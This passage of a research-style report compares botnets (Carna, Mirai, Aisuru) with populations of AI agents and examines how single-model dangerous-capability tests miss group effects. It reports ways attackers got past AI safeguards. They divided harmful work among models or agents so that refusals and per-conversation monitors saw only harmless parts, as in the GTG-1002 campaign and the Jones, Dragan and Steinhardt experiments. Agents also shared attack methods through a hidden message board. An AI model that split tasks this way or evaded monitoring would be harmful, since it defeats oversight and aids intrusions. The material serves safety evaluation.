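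The method wrongly flagged only 37 machines in eight years, but that count is uncertain because nobody had an independent record of who the attackers were. Javed and Paxson counted a flag as correct if the machine never managed to log in, or if the laboratory's own incident records confirmed a break-in. They had no way to count the attacks that the method missed. Their model predicts a false alarm in one of every 3,720 groups, or about four in eight years at the laboratory's five groups a day. (The paper gives sixteen, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) When they ran the detector on data from which they had removed the attacks, it raised twelve false alarms, which suggests that real users' failures cluster even more than the model allows.

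Many of the 35 campaigns were also easier to detect than the word "distributed" suggests. Five involved ten machines or fewer. Javed and Paxson acknowledge that a per-source threshold could have caught a large share of the campaigns if it had counted each source's attempts across the whole site instead of on one server at a time. They name only three that this count would also have missed. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining the records of many servers, and the more sophisticated statistics were necessary in only a few cases.

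### Larger records, 2017 to 2026

Later records are far larger, and in all of them a small minority of sources does most of the guessing. *Mining Threat Intelligence from Billion-scale SSH Brute-Force Attacks*, by Wu, Cao and colleagues, analysed 11 billion attack records collected by a decoy network at a US supercomputing centre over 1,000 days from February 2017. About 4.5 million addresses took part, but those that returned in more than one month made over 70% of the attempts. Some of the attacks were clearly coordinated. In four days of December 2017, 64 addresses in 20 countries tried the same digital login key a total of 90 times.

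Decoys have no legitimate users, so they are little help in measuring how often a defence would lock out the wrong person. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Where The Wild Things Are*, instead used four years of records from about 500 real servers at CloudLab, a computing facility for researchers. They classed any address that never logged in successfully as an attacker. The busiest 1% of attacking addresses made 78% of the failed login attempts, and the busiest 22% made 99%. Blocking only the busiest addresses would therefore stop most of the attempts, but stopping the last 1% would mean finding the other 78% of addresses, most of which made very few. More than half of the attacking addresses tried only one username.

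Singh and colleagues then compared usernames across sources. Attackers tend to work through lists of usernames, and the same list turns up at many addresses over months or years. A defence that blocked sources whose guesses matched a known list stopped 99.5% of attacks, while the usual rate-based blocking stopped 66.1%. It also locked out far fewer legitimate users. In live use at CloudLab, it caught about four fifths of the attacks that other defences had missed. An attacker who stopped using shared lists would presumably be harder to catch this way.

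Abdollahi, Asadi and Ricci's *NOD*, presented in February 2026, supports studying attackers as a population but adds little evidence on the quiet ones. It analyses 89 million attempts from 77,886 addresses, recorded over 68 days from November 2022, and argues that examining one source at a time obscures how attackers divide their effort and where they coordinate. Its method ranks sources by how many attempts they make and how many usernames and machines they try. It picks out 6.7% of the addresses, which made 67% of the attempts. This is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate first, but a machine that makes two guesses and disappears will never rank highly.

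In the newest record, *The Behavior of Coordinated SSH Brute Force Attacks* (Nason 2026), a single decoy on a home network logged more than 20 million login attempts in about 100 days, up to May 2026. Some sources worked at very steady rates, which Nason took as a sign that a controller was setting quotas. About 700,000 of the events had the same software fingerprint, a set of technical details that differs from one login program to another. Nason concludes that a single managed toolkit was behind them, but unrelated attackers who had downloaded the same program would leave the same fingerprint.

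### What a common controller adds

Sality and the campaigns at Berkeley clearly show why defenders need to look at aggregate activity. An administrator who examined any one source would have found a single probe or a couple of failed logins, and would have been right to ignore it. The evidence of an attack appeared only when the activity of many sources was combined. Better methods for judging individual sources would not have solved this, because the quiet sources had done nothing else to judge.

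But in the Sality scan, a controller chose the target, handed out the addresses and collected the replies. The same was probably true of most of the Berkeley campaigns. Because each case involved one operator with many machines, these cases cannot show that separately deployed agents would accomplish anything similar. If three million strangers had each sent a Sality machine's share of the probes for their own reasons, they would still have reached about 70% of the telescope's addresses, based on the earlier figure for random probing. But each would have held only a few scattered results, and nobody would have had the list that attackers apparently used in Zurich.

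Password guessing does not depend on collecting results in this way. The roughly 840,000 addresses in CloudLab's records surely belonged to more than one operator, although nobody knows how many. The danger to a server with a weak password depends on how many different guesses arrive, whoever sends them, so unrelated attackers can add to one another's chances of success without meaning to. The danger grows more slowly than the number of attackers, because many of them use the same lists and so fail on the same accounts. CloudLab's servers refused all passwords, so its records cannot show how often these combined guesses would have succeeded.

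The first step of Javed and Paxson's method, the alarm, would still work against separate operators, because the site-wide failure rate rises by the same amount whether one person sends a thousand machines or a thousand people send one each. The second step, identifying the participants, would not work, because it relies on the servers and usernames that machines have in common when they follow one controller's orders. Independent attackers might share none of these, or they might share many because they all run the same program, in which case the method would wrongly report a single campaign. Anyone who monitors AI agents across several providers will face the same ambiguity when the agents share a model.

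## Botnets of simple devices, 2012 to 2026

Several of the largest botnets since the Sality scan have run on home routers, security cameras and television boxes instead of ordinary computers. These devices have slow processors and little memory, and none could plan or carry out a break-in that its controller had not already programmed. They are about as weak as an agent can be, so their record shows what large numbers alone can achieve.

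### The Carna census of 2012

In March 2013, an anonymous person or group published a survey of every IPv4 address, along with a report called *Internet Census 2012*. To run the survey, they had taken over about 420,000 devices with missing or obvious passwords, mostly consumer routers and set-top boxes. They called the botnet Carna and presented it as harmless research, though they had no permission to use any of the devices.

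Each device probed about ten addresses a second. At that rate, one device would need more than eleven years to try the 3.6 billion addresses in the study's count, while 100,000 devices would need an hour. During 2012, the botnet sent 52 billion pings, which only check whether a machine is there, and about 4 trillion probes for particular services. About 420 million addresses answered pings more than once between June and October, and 165 million had at least one common service open to strangers.

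Roughly 70% of the unprotected devices were too small or too limited to run Carna's program. Carna's operators still used some of them for a few days to trace the routes that data takes across the internet, which produced another 68 million records.

Since the authors were anonymous, other researchers had to check whether the census had really happened. *Carna Botnet Scans*, by CAIDA, the measurement group that runs the San Diego network telescope, reports that the telescope recorded a large rise in the right type of probe between April and September 2012, which matched the published logs. Maan (2014) compared the ping results for one block of 65,536 addresses with local records and found that about 94% agreed. Krenc and colleagues (2014) concluded that the measurements were real but had serious flaws.

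CAIDA found one of the flaws because Carna's logs listed many addresses in CAIDA's own telescope as working web servers, although no machines exist there. Intermediary servers in some of the bots' own networks had probably answered in place of the targets. CAIDA estimated that this could affect about 3% of some of the logs. This is a case of correlated failure, because every bot behind the same intermediary would report the same nonexistent server, and repeating the probe from more of those bots would seem to confirm the mistake.

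The Carna census did not strictly need a botnet. Its four trillion probes amount to about 1,100 passes over the address space. Scanning software released in 2013 took under 45 minutes per pass, so one fast machine could have sent that many simple probes in about five weeks, though many of Carna's were more complicated. The devices supplied free capacity, but people still needed six months to work out the strategy and build the system that assigned the work and collected the results.

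### Mirai

Carna only gathered information. Four years later, the Mirai botnet used similar devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send traffic to a target until it can no longer serve its real users. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of its activity.

"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" (2017) combined several kinds of record because each showed only part of the botnet. The researchers' network telescope, which monitored 4.7 million addresses, received 116 billion probes carrying a pattern peculiar to Mirai. These came from 55.4 million source addresses, but home devices change address often, so the researchers instead counted the addresses scanning at the start of each hour. That count peaked at about 600,000, so the total number of source addresses was about 90 times the botnet's peak size.

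The telescope could not show what the devices were, so the team used replies that an internet-wide scanning service had collected from the same addresses within twenty minutes of a Mirai scan. They could identify under a third of the replies, and most of those came from cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. They also examined 1,028 samples of the malware to find the controllers' servers, and used records of internet name lookups to work out which servers belonged together. To record the attacks, the company Akamai ran a program that imitated an infected device and logged the commands it received. After the team removed duplicates, the commands covered 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets.

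In August 2016, Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The botnet had 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at about 600,000 in late November and fell to roughly 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

On 21 September 2016, the Mirai botnet attacked Krebs on Security, a blog about computer crime by the journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second (Gbps), 35 times the size of the average attack on the site. That month it also attacked the hosting company OVH with nearly 1,000 Gbps, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. In October, a series of attacks on Dyn, a company that translates website names into addresses, left many people unable to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. Dyn estimated that about 100,000 devices took part, according to The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest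 botnet on the whole?* (2017).

Victims' records helped to link the attacks to Mirai. About 96% of the addresses in two samples from attacks on Krebs's site had also sent Mirai probes to the telescope. For Dyn the figure was 71%, so other machines may have taken part. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the attacker's actual target was video game services, because the servers under attack at Dyn handled names for Sony's PlayStation network and the same botnet was attacking other gaming companies that day. If so, the disruption to Amazon and the others was a side effect.

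If all 200,000 to 300,000 devices joined the largest attack on Krebs's site, each sent only 2 to 3 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one video call. Most of the devices had scanned at under 250 bytes per second, about a thousandth of that rate, so an estimate of their attack capacity based on their scanning would have been far too low.

### Larger botnets, 2025 and 2026

The largest attacks have since grown about fiftyfold. The *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* from Cloudflare, a company that shields websites against such attacks, describes a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps), or 31,400 Gbps. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* links it to a botnet called Aisuru and dates it to November 2025. The previous year's largest attack was less than a fifth that size.

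Cloudflare had estimated that Aisuru controlled between 1 and 4 million devices. If they all took part in the record attack, each sent between 8 and 31 Mbps on average, several times as much as a Mirai device. Better home connections probably explain much of the difference. Mirai's devices were concentrated in South America and Southeast Asia, often on slow lines, whereas Krebs on Security reported in October 2025 that Aisuru drew most of its traffic from customers of American internet providers. The estimate of Aisuru's size spans a wide range because it has long been hard to count devices by address. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* found that 74% of the attacking addresses were active for two days or less, which also means that a list of addresses to block soon goes out of date.

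In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had taken over more than 3 million devices and issued over 300,000 attack commands. ("IoT", the Internet of Things, means everyday devices with a network connection.) Their operators also sold access to other criminals.

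The effect of the operation is unclear. Cloudflare (2026) reports blocking about 130 attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of the year, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. The company suggests that the fall may reflect the action against the four botnets, but that action came in March, before the second-quarter rise. The arrest of KimWolf's alleged operator in May fits the timing better, though the figures don't prove a connection. Smaller attacks kept increasing. In the third quarter, Cloudflare blocked about three times as many attacks in total as a year earlier, and 98% of them were under 1 Gbps.

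### Home connections for rent

Botnet operators can also make money by renting out their devices' internet addresses. A residential proxy service passes a customer's traffic through somebody's home connection, so it seems to come from that home. Krebs on Security reported in October 2025 that Aisuru's operators had begun renting hundreds of thousands of devices to such services. Customers use these services to commit fraud, take over accounts and copy websites in bulk, including for AI projects.

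Google and the FBI moved against several of these networks in 2026:

- In January, Google took down domains belonging to IPIDEA. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) reports that more than 550 groups Google tracks had used its addresses in a single week, including groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- In July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains tied to NetNut, a service that security firms had linked to a botnet of at least two million devices, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026).
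- In November, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of 1.3 million television boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the boxes had shipped with the malware already on them, and that the action would probably cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised systems.

One controller used millions of addresses in the Sality scan, whereas hundreds of separate groups shared IPIDEA's pool of addresses, so two suspicious connections from one home may be unrelated. The devices provided only a place to send traffic from. The customers did everything that required skill, such as choosing a company to break into and deciding what to do once inside.

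### Volume and skill

Adding devices helps with a task when each device can already do a piece of it. The gains differ from task to task.

| Task | Effect of adding devices | Where the gains stop |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a target with traffic | Traffic rises in proportion, if the devices attack together | The target is offline, or the networks leading to it are full |
| Probing addresses | Coverage rises in proportion if a controller divides the work, and more slowly if it does not | Every address has had a probe |
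| Guessing passwords | The chance of success rises with the number of different guesses | The password is on nobody's list |
| Finding a new kind of weakness | None | No device can do any part of the task |

The number of devices needed for a flood attack depends on the target. Cloudflare says that 100 Mbps is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and that 100 Gbps can knock most unprotected data centres offline. At 2.5 Mbps per device, a Mirai botnet would need 40 devices for the first and 40,000 for the second. The attack has a critical size, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model of agents that seize computers, but here it is set by the victim's defences.

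Mirai's growth shows that adding bots does not add skill. The original botnet spread by trying a fixed list of 62 factory-set logins. With more bots, a device with a listed login would be infected sooner, but a device with any other password was safe however many bots there were. Because every bot used the same list, they all failed on the same devices, and this correlated failure limited the botnet's coverage. Infections rose to 600,000 in late November only after a person added a way to break into another class of home router, which the bots could not have done themselves.

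Building these botnets did not always take great skill. Antonakakis and colleagues stress that Mirai used a novice's methods, and the botnet that brought down Dyn showed no sign of improvements to the published code. Someone still had to write that code, but copying it to another device then took no skill.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

In all these botnets, a controller told the devices what to do. That control matters most for floods, where the traffic adds up only if it reaches the same target at the same time. Separately deployed AI agents have no such controller, although a popular announcement could still send many of them to one website at once.

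Mirai offers a partial test of what happens without a common controller, because its source code appeared online at the end of September 2016 and other people began running their own botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though one person may have run more than one group. Instead of merging, the botnets removed rival malware from devices they infected, and some attacked each other's control servers. The peak of 600,000 infected devices therefore overstates what any one operator could have directed at a victim.

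Mirai's operators fought partly because they wanted the same devices, and the malware was designed to keep rivals off each device it infected. AI agents that rent computing power have less reason to compete, and any number of them can read the same public web page. Separate operators who use agents to gather information might therefore obstruct one another much less than Mirai's operators did.

Bots under one controller also run nearly identical code, while AI agents with different owners may use different models, instructions and tools. But when many owners rent the same model, an update by its developer can change all their agents at once, which could make separately owned agents more alike in this respect than separately owned botnets. After Mirai's code leaked, one operator's improvements to the malware did not change the other operators' bots.

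The largest difference between infected devices and AI agents is judgement. An infected camera carries out any command it can, while an AI agent may refuse a harmful request or misunderstand it, so an operator can rely on it less. An agent can also interpret what it finds and try something else, which may give it a small chance of completing a task that a camera cannot do. With enough independent attempts, a small chance can become a likely success. Evidence from botnets doesn't establish which skilled tasks AI agents have made possible in this way. Costs also differ, because a botnet's controller steals the devices and their electricity, while somebody has to pay for each attempt by an AI agent.

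Botnets are also easier to disrupt than a population with no controller, since the police can seize the servers that issue commands. Separately deployed agents have no such servers, though a company that supplies their model could close accounts. Even for botnets, the effect of removing a controller may not last once the code is public. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty (Censys, *Mirai and Its Heirs*), but unrelated people later ran dozens of variants. In August 2026 alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, about a fifth of all network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

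## Dangerous-capability tests of single models and what they leave out, 2023 to 2026

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or substantially help with, a seriously harmful task. AI companies run these evaluations before releasing a model and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs. Nearly all of them test one copy of one model. Testing a single camera infected with Mirai in this way would not have shown what hundreds of thousands of them could do to a website.

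### How an evaluation works

The developer starts by choosing a threat and deciding how much capability would be too much. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets such thresholds in a written policy. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses a higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

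In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a *System Card* (2026) that reports on the model's testing. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Opus 5 passes the lower threshold, so it treats the model as if it does and applies safeguards such as real-time conversation filters and security against theft of the model. It concluded that Opus 5 does not reach the higher threshold.

Testers can't let a model attack real targets, so they build tasks that stand in for the threat. One of Anthropic's hacking tests, developed with the browser maker Mozilla, uses 50 groups of crashes in an old version of Firefox. The model works on an isolated copy of part of the browser, without some of its usual defences, and must turn a crash into a working attack that copies a secret. It gets five attempts at each group, or 250 in all. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 attempts (52%), its predecessor Opus 4.8 in 22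 (9%) and the stronger Mythos 5 in 221 (88%). Anthropic turned off the security filters that ordinary customers face, so the scores show what the models can do without them.

Every test also has a limit on turns, hours or tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed an early version of Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated network attack. The model completed the attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. On a harder simulation, which no model had finished, it reached step 22 of 23.

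Finally, the developer compares the results with the threshold. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that thresholds often rest on measurable indicators such as test scores, and that crossing one calls for specific action. This comparison can involve considerable judgement. Anthropic has a set of tasks for ruling out the ability to automate AI research, with scores that correspond to hours of human work. For example, making one piece of code run 300 times faster counts as 40 hours, and Opus 5 made it run 449 times faster. Recent models pass the mark on all but two of these tasks. A low score would have ruled the capability out, but a high score doesn't prove that a model has it. Anthropic therefore relied mostly on its staff's experience of working with Opus 5, which did not seem close to replacing them.

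Outside testers add some independence, but they may test a different question from the developer's. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR did not set out to check whether the model complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes external testing as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research, which can be true even if the testing was not designed to check that conclusion. The thresholds also change. According to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons.

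Companies have tested models one at a time since their first frameworks. Jones and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shevlane and colleagues at Google, and policies that OpenAI and Anthropic published that year, as examples of how companies assess the misuse of individual models. In 2026, Anthropic still begins its risk assessments with "capability evaluations of individual models". Its periodic risk reports cover all of its models together but draw on the same tests.

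### From one copy to every deployment

An evaluation can show that one copy of a model fails at a task within a certain budget. A developer wants to know whether anyone could accomplish the task with the released model, including many people who each use it a little. The result helps answer that question only if the test conditions resemble those of deployment, and the two differ in several ways.

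The most obvious difference is the number of copies. As the coverage formula implies, an agent that fails a short test may still succeed somewhere in hundreds of attempts. In another test, Anthropic gave Opus 5 about 830 starting points in open-source software and asked it to find and exploit an unknown flaw from each. The model took control of the program in four cases. A tester who tried ten of the starting points at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing no such success, but 830 copies, each working from a different starting point, would together have produced about four. Many more copies working from the same 830 points might add little, because their failures would be correlated.

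Evaluations also limit how many tokens each attempt can use, but no limit applies to a model's users as a group. If 10,000 people each use a million tokens, they use 10 billion in total, or 100 times the AI Security Institute's limit for one attempt. This comparison exaggerates the danger unless many of the attempts could lead to the same harm or their partial results fit together.

Test attempts normally start with no record of earlier ones, whereas deployed agents can leave notes that others read. Anderson reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used methods that other agents had posted to a hidden message board, and may have succeeded where they would otherwise have failed. Those agents had one operator, but agents with different operators could also learn from each other through a public web page.

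A developer can test its own models in combination, but it can't control which other companies' models its customers use alongside them. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 50 models already make 1,225 pairs. Each new release by anyone creates more, so a test can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues therefore argue that developers should keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use.

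Harm spread over many accounts is the hardest case for these tests, because most of them score whether a single agent completes a whole task. An agent that scans a thousandth of a network has not completed a harmful task, so its contribution does not count as a success. Some tests give credit for partial progress. One of Anthropic's hacking tests divides an attack into 16 measurable steps, which could help show what a weak agent might contribute to a group, but it doesn't test whether a different agent could continue from where the first one stopped.

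The safeguards have a similar limitation. For Opus 5, a monitoring program examines the model's internal activity in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. This works if the conversation contains something recognisably harmful, but it may not if each conversation holds only a harmless-looking part of a larger job, like the three record requests that revealed Daniel's party. Anderson cites an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent's record separately failed against harmful tasks divided among several agents.

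### Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's test of combined models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's 2024 paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, was the first direct test of whether models that are safe alone remain safe in combination. In the test, an adversary has a set of models and wants an output with some harmful property. At each turn, the adversary looks at everything produced so far, then chooses a model and a prompt. The adversary wins if any output has the property, and loses after a fixed number of failed turns.

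The adversary must also be unable to produce the output unaided. Otherwise it could ask any model to copy out the answer, and its success would not be evidence about the models. Jones and colleagues treat cases where M contains only one model, or copies of one model, as ordinary single-model misuse. The gain they look for comes from models with different strengths, so their results are evidence about combining different models, not about the effect of using more of them.

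The experiments paired a more capable model that was trained to refuse harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied but often could not do the work, so neither was enough for an adversary on its own. On the hacking tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet refused at least 96% of the time, while the two weaker models, both from Mistral, responded 99% of the time.

The table gives some of the success rates. The figure for each model alone is the better of two results, one from a single request and one from a divided task in which the same model did every part. The second result separates the effect of combining models from the effect of dividing the work.

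| Task and models | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| The same (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| The same (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| Scripts for hacking (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Explicit images, ordinary activities (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 4% | 0% | 14% |
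| Explicit images, yoga on a beach (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 12% | 1% | 54% |

The fourth task was to write social media posts that would turn particular users against a politician. Combining models improved the results by 5% when the posts targeted one user and by 33% when they had to work on two users at once.

In a summary for the conference, Jones and colleagues say that combinations of models sometimes did ten times better. The first row of the table shows a gain of that size, but it is not typical. Mistral 7B's success rate roughly doubled, and Mixtral's rose by only a quarter. When Mixtral was paired with the smallest Claude model instead, the pair did no better at writing flawed code than Mixtral alone. Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow because success rates generally rose when either the weaker or the stronger model was better. Success rates may well rise,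 but the advantage of combining models may not, because a weaker model that improves enough will be able to do the task alone.

The scoring was also rather artificial. Jones and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-4, judge whether the code worked and contained the flaw, because paying experts to check about 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers also struggled to judge the code without AI help. They labelled the images by hand, without knowing which system had made each one. GPT-4 also simulated the social media users, based on posts from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation. GPT-4's mistakes could easily shift the success rates by a few points, but they would have to be heavily biased towards the combinations to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

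A more serious objection is that Jones and colleagues didn't try very hard to trick the stronger models into complying. A skilled attacker might have got better results from one of those models alone. They accept this for some of their tasks, but reply that combinations would remain dangerous even if nobody could trick the stronger model, because it never has to produce anything harmful.

Later events support their main point but do not repeat the experiment. The low-skilled attacker who broke into firewalls in early 2026 used several commercial AI services. Anderson writes that the hacking group GTG-1002 spread an espionage campaign over several agents that all ran Claude, and got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Under Jones and colleagues' framework, this would count as misuse of a single model, because all the agents were copies. Using several copies still helped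 the attackers, because the safeguards checked each agent's work separately.

### Multi-agent tests in system cards

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues warned that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Their evidence included Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's experiment. They called for tests of whether groups of agents have new or greater dangerous capabilities, such as manipulation or overriding safeguards. They also wanted open-ended simulations, and studies of how well such tests match real deployments.

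Hammond and colleagues give an example from chemistry. A system that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals might each be too narrow to pose much danger. Connected in a loop of testing and revision, they could perhaps design dangerous compounds far beyond what any of them could manage alone. The researchers acknowledge that such ideas are speculative, and their discussion of group-level goals and abilities is the only part of their survey of risks without a case study. They explain that evidence is scarce because running many copies of a leading model is expensive, realistic test environments are hard to build, and the existing mathematical methods for detecting new group abilities need a lot of computation and have not yet proved useful. Their argument is a good reason to run such tests, but the results are hard to predict from it.

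Some developers have started to test groups of agents. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards were Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing businesses, and some basic ones for Opus 5. His list omits a search test, described in the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), in which Anthropic had Opus 4.5 direct other Claude models. With small, cheap models as assistants, Opus scored about 12 points higher than it did alone. The newsletter *mythos 5 just got released* reports that groups also outperformed every single-agent version in a search test for Mythos 5.

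Anthropic tested groups of Opus 5 agents on two tasks: finding obscure information on the web, and rebuilding a computer program from its finished version and documentation. In one arrangement, five or ten copies received the same task and could message one another. In the other, a lead agent could start any number of assistants, and each assistant received only the lead's instructions. The team of ten answered 93.6% of the search questions correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes a group version of the program-rebuilding task.

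Both of these 2026 documents place the group tests among the measures of general ability, and their chapters on hacking and catastrophic risks list no group tests. This division is questionable because much of reconnaissance also involves finding hard-to-locate information on the web. Anthropic has measured how well a group performs a skill that matters for harm, but it has not connected the result to a danger threshold. The agents in these tests also worked for one operator on a common task, so the results are weak evidence about agents that strangers deploy for different purposes.

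### Whether one strong agent can stand in for a group

There is a good argument that separate group tests are often unnecessary. One agent can imitate a group by making attempts one after another and keeping notes on them. If one copy with a budget of n × b tokens can do anything that n copies with b tokens each can do, then testing one copy with the larger budget sets an upper limit on the group's capability. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt make a similar assumption in their framework, which treats copies of a model as repeated use of one model. Anderson provides some evidence for the argument, reporting that in Anthropic's research, groups and single agents found similar numbers of software vulnerabilities for the same number of tokens.

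The argument holds only if the single agent is at least as capable as every member of the group in every way that matters, which rules out many mixtures of models. It also assumes that speed does not matter and that one long attempt does not get stuck on an early mistake that a fresh copy would avoid. Anderson thinks real attacks benefit more from coordination than the vulnerability research suggests. Current models rarely connect findings from different fields unprompted, so if one agent asks another to look for a particular kind of weakness, the second could find one it would have missed.

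An upper limit is also useful only if the single agent fails. Opus 5 usually completed the simulated attack on a company network, and a full attack presumably includes some reconnaissance, so the test can't show that groups of weaker agents are incapable of reconnaissance. The developer has to rely instead on safeguards, which must recognise a group even when each member does very little.

Evaluators try to get more out of a single agent by raising budgets and using scaffolds, the surrounding programs that give a model its tools and manage its attempts. In the 16-step hacking test, Anthropic raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12. In one version, it also told the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early, which raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 steps to 10.14, or from 60% to 63% if every step was available in every case.

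Anthropic also reports that three attempts together reached 70% of the steps. Repeated attempts therefore gained more than encouragement did, and an ordinary evaluation already measures, on a small scale, how much several attempts cover together. Evaluators could extend this to more attempts with little new tooling. But Anthropic says it did not use a custom scaffold to improve scores on this test, and a determined attacker might use one. Testing with larger budgets and better scaffolds would help show what many copies of a model could do with a larger total budget, but it wouldn't show what other companies' models could add, or whether anyone would notice a harm spread over many accounts.

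### Teams of deliberately limited agents

Some researchers think many limited agents are safer than one powerful agent. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building AI systems from agents whose abilities, permissions and resources are deliberately restricted. They call an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals if some constraint stops it from achieving all of them perfectly, or from pursuing them without cost. A bounded agent can still be strong at some tasks, as a calculator is nearly perfect at arithmetic but can't prove a theorem.

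One argument for such systems is that they are easier to control. A general model may have harmful abilities that its developer can't remove without damaging useful ones, whereas a designer can give each agent in a team only the abilities and access it needs. Hyland and colleagues argue, for example, that no single office assistant should be able to read private data, read untrusted web pages and communicate freely with the outside world, because a malicious page could trick it into sending the data away. If designers divided those permissions among several agents and recorded what passed between them, people could also trace a failure to the agent responsible and correct it.

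Hyland and colleagues do not claim that a bounded team is always better than a single powerful agent. The team gets less general ability from the same computing power, a trade-off they consider worthwhile. If the agent that directs the others has unrestricted access and broad abilities, the designer has only recreated the single powerful agent. Agents with different owners may also collude, and one owner may pose as many (a Sybil attack).

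Hyland and colleagues agree with Hammond and colleagues that a group can do things that none of its members can, and point to cells, firms and markets as examples. The two groups of researchers disagree over whether anyone can keep that ability within safe limits. In a bounded team, a designer decides which agents may communicate and can test the whole team before using it. Separately deployed agents may be just as limited individually, but nobody has designed the connections between them, and an attacker can combine them for a purpose that their developers never tested.

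## Experiments on whether groups of AI agents outperform one, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, experiments comparing groups of AI agents with a single agent have produced results ranging from large gains to large losses, partly because the comparisons differ. Many of the groups used far more computation than the single agent. Most could exchange messages, which agents deployed by strangers mostly can't do. Several of the most impressive results come from very strong models, so they may not carry over to weak agents.

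### More attempts and a vote

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, made the best-known early claim that groups of agents outperform one. They asked a model the same question up to 40 times and took the most common answer. Each "agent" was usually one of these answers, and these agents never communicated. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama2-13B, from 35% to 59%. Llama2-70B, about five times larger, got 54% with a single answer.

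Voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 35% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A vote among 40 of its answers will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, the vote will usually be wrong, and adding more answers makes an error more likely.

Li and colleagues did not compare the models at equal computation. Forty answers from the small model take roughly seven times as much computation as one answer from the large model. The large model reached 74% when it also voted among 40 answers. On a harder set of mathematics problems, voting raised the small model's score only from 3% to 9%.

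A vote is also a stricter test than coverage. If only one agent in 40 finds the right answer, the vote discards it, but one success is enough on tasks where anyone can see that an attempt has worked. Voting results can therefore understate what a population could do on those tasks.

Voting can make agents worse. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes an agent that proposed several actions at each step on a website and took the most common one. On one set of web tasks, its success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal per step to 15.1% with 20, probably because the model described the same sensible action in different ways, which split the vote.

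*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), by Qian and colleagues, extended the case for more agents to groups that work together, some with over a thousand members. As the groups grew, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, so there was a limit to what extra agents could add.

### Comparisons at equal computation

Later researchers asked how much of a group's advantage would remain if a single model had the same amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies to address this question. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, had tested debates in which five agents read each other's answers and revised their own. The debating agents were right 71.5% of the time, compared with an average of 67.0% for a single answer. But a vote among the five agents' first answers, before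 any debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

A group of agents beat a single model answering once in 123 of the comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times. He acknowledges that the nine studies are not a fair sample, since six of them were sceptical audits of earlier claims.

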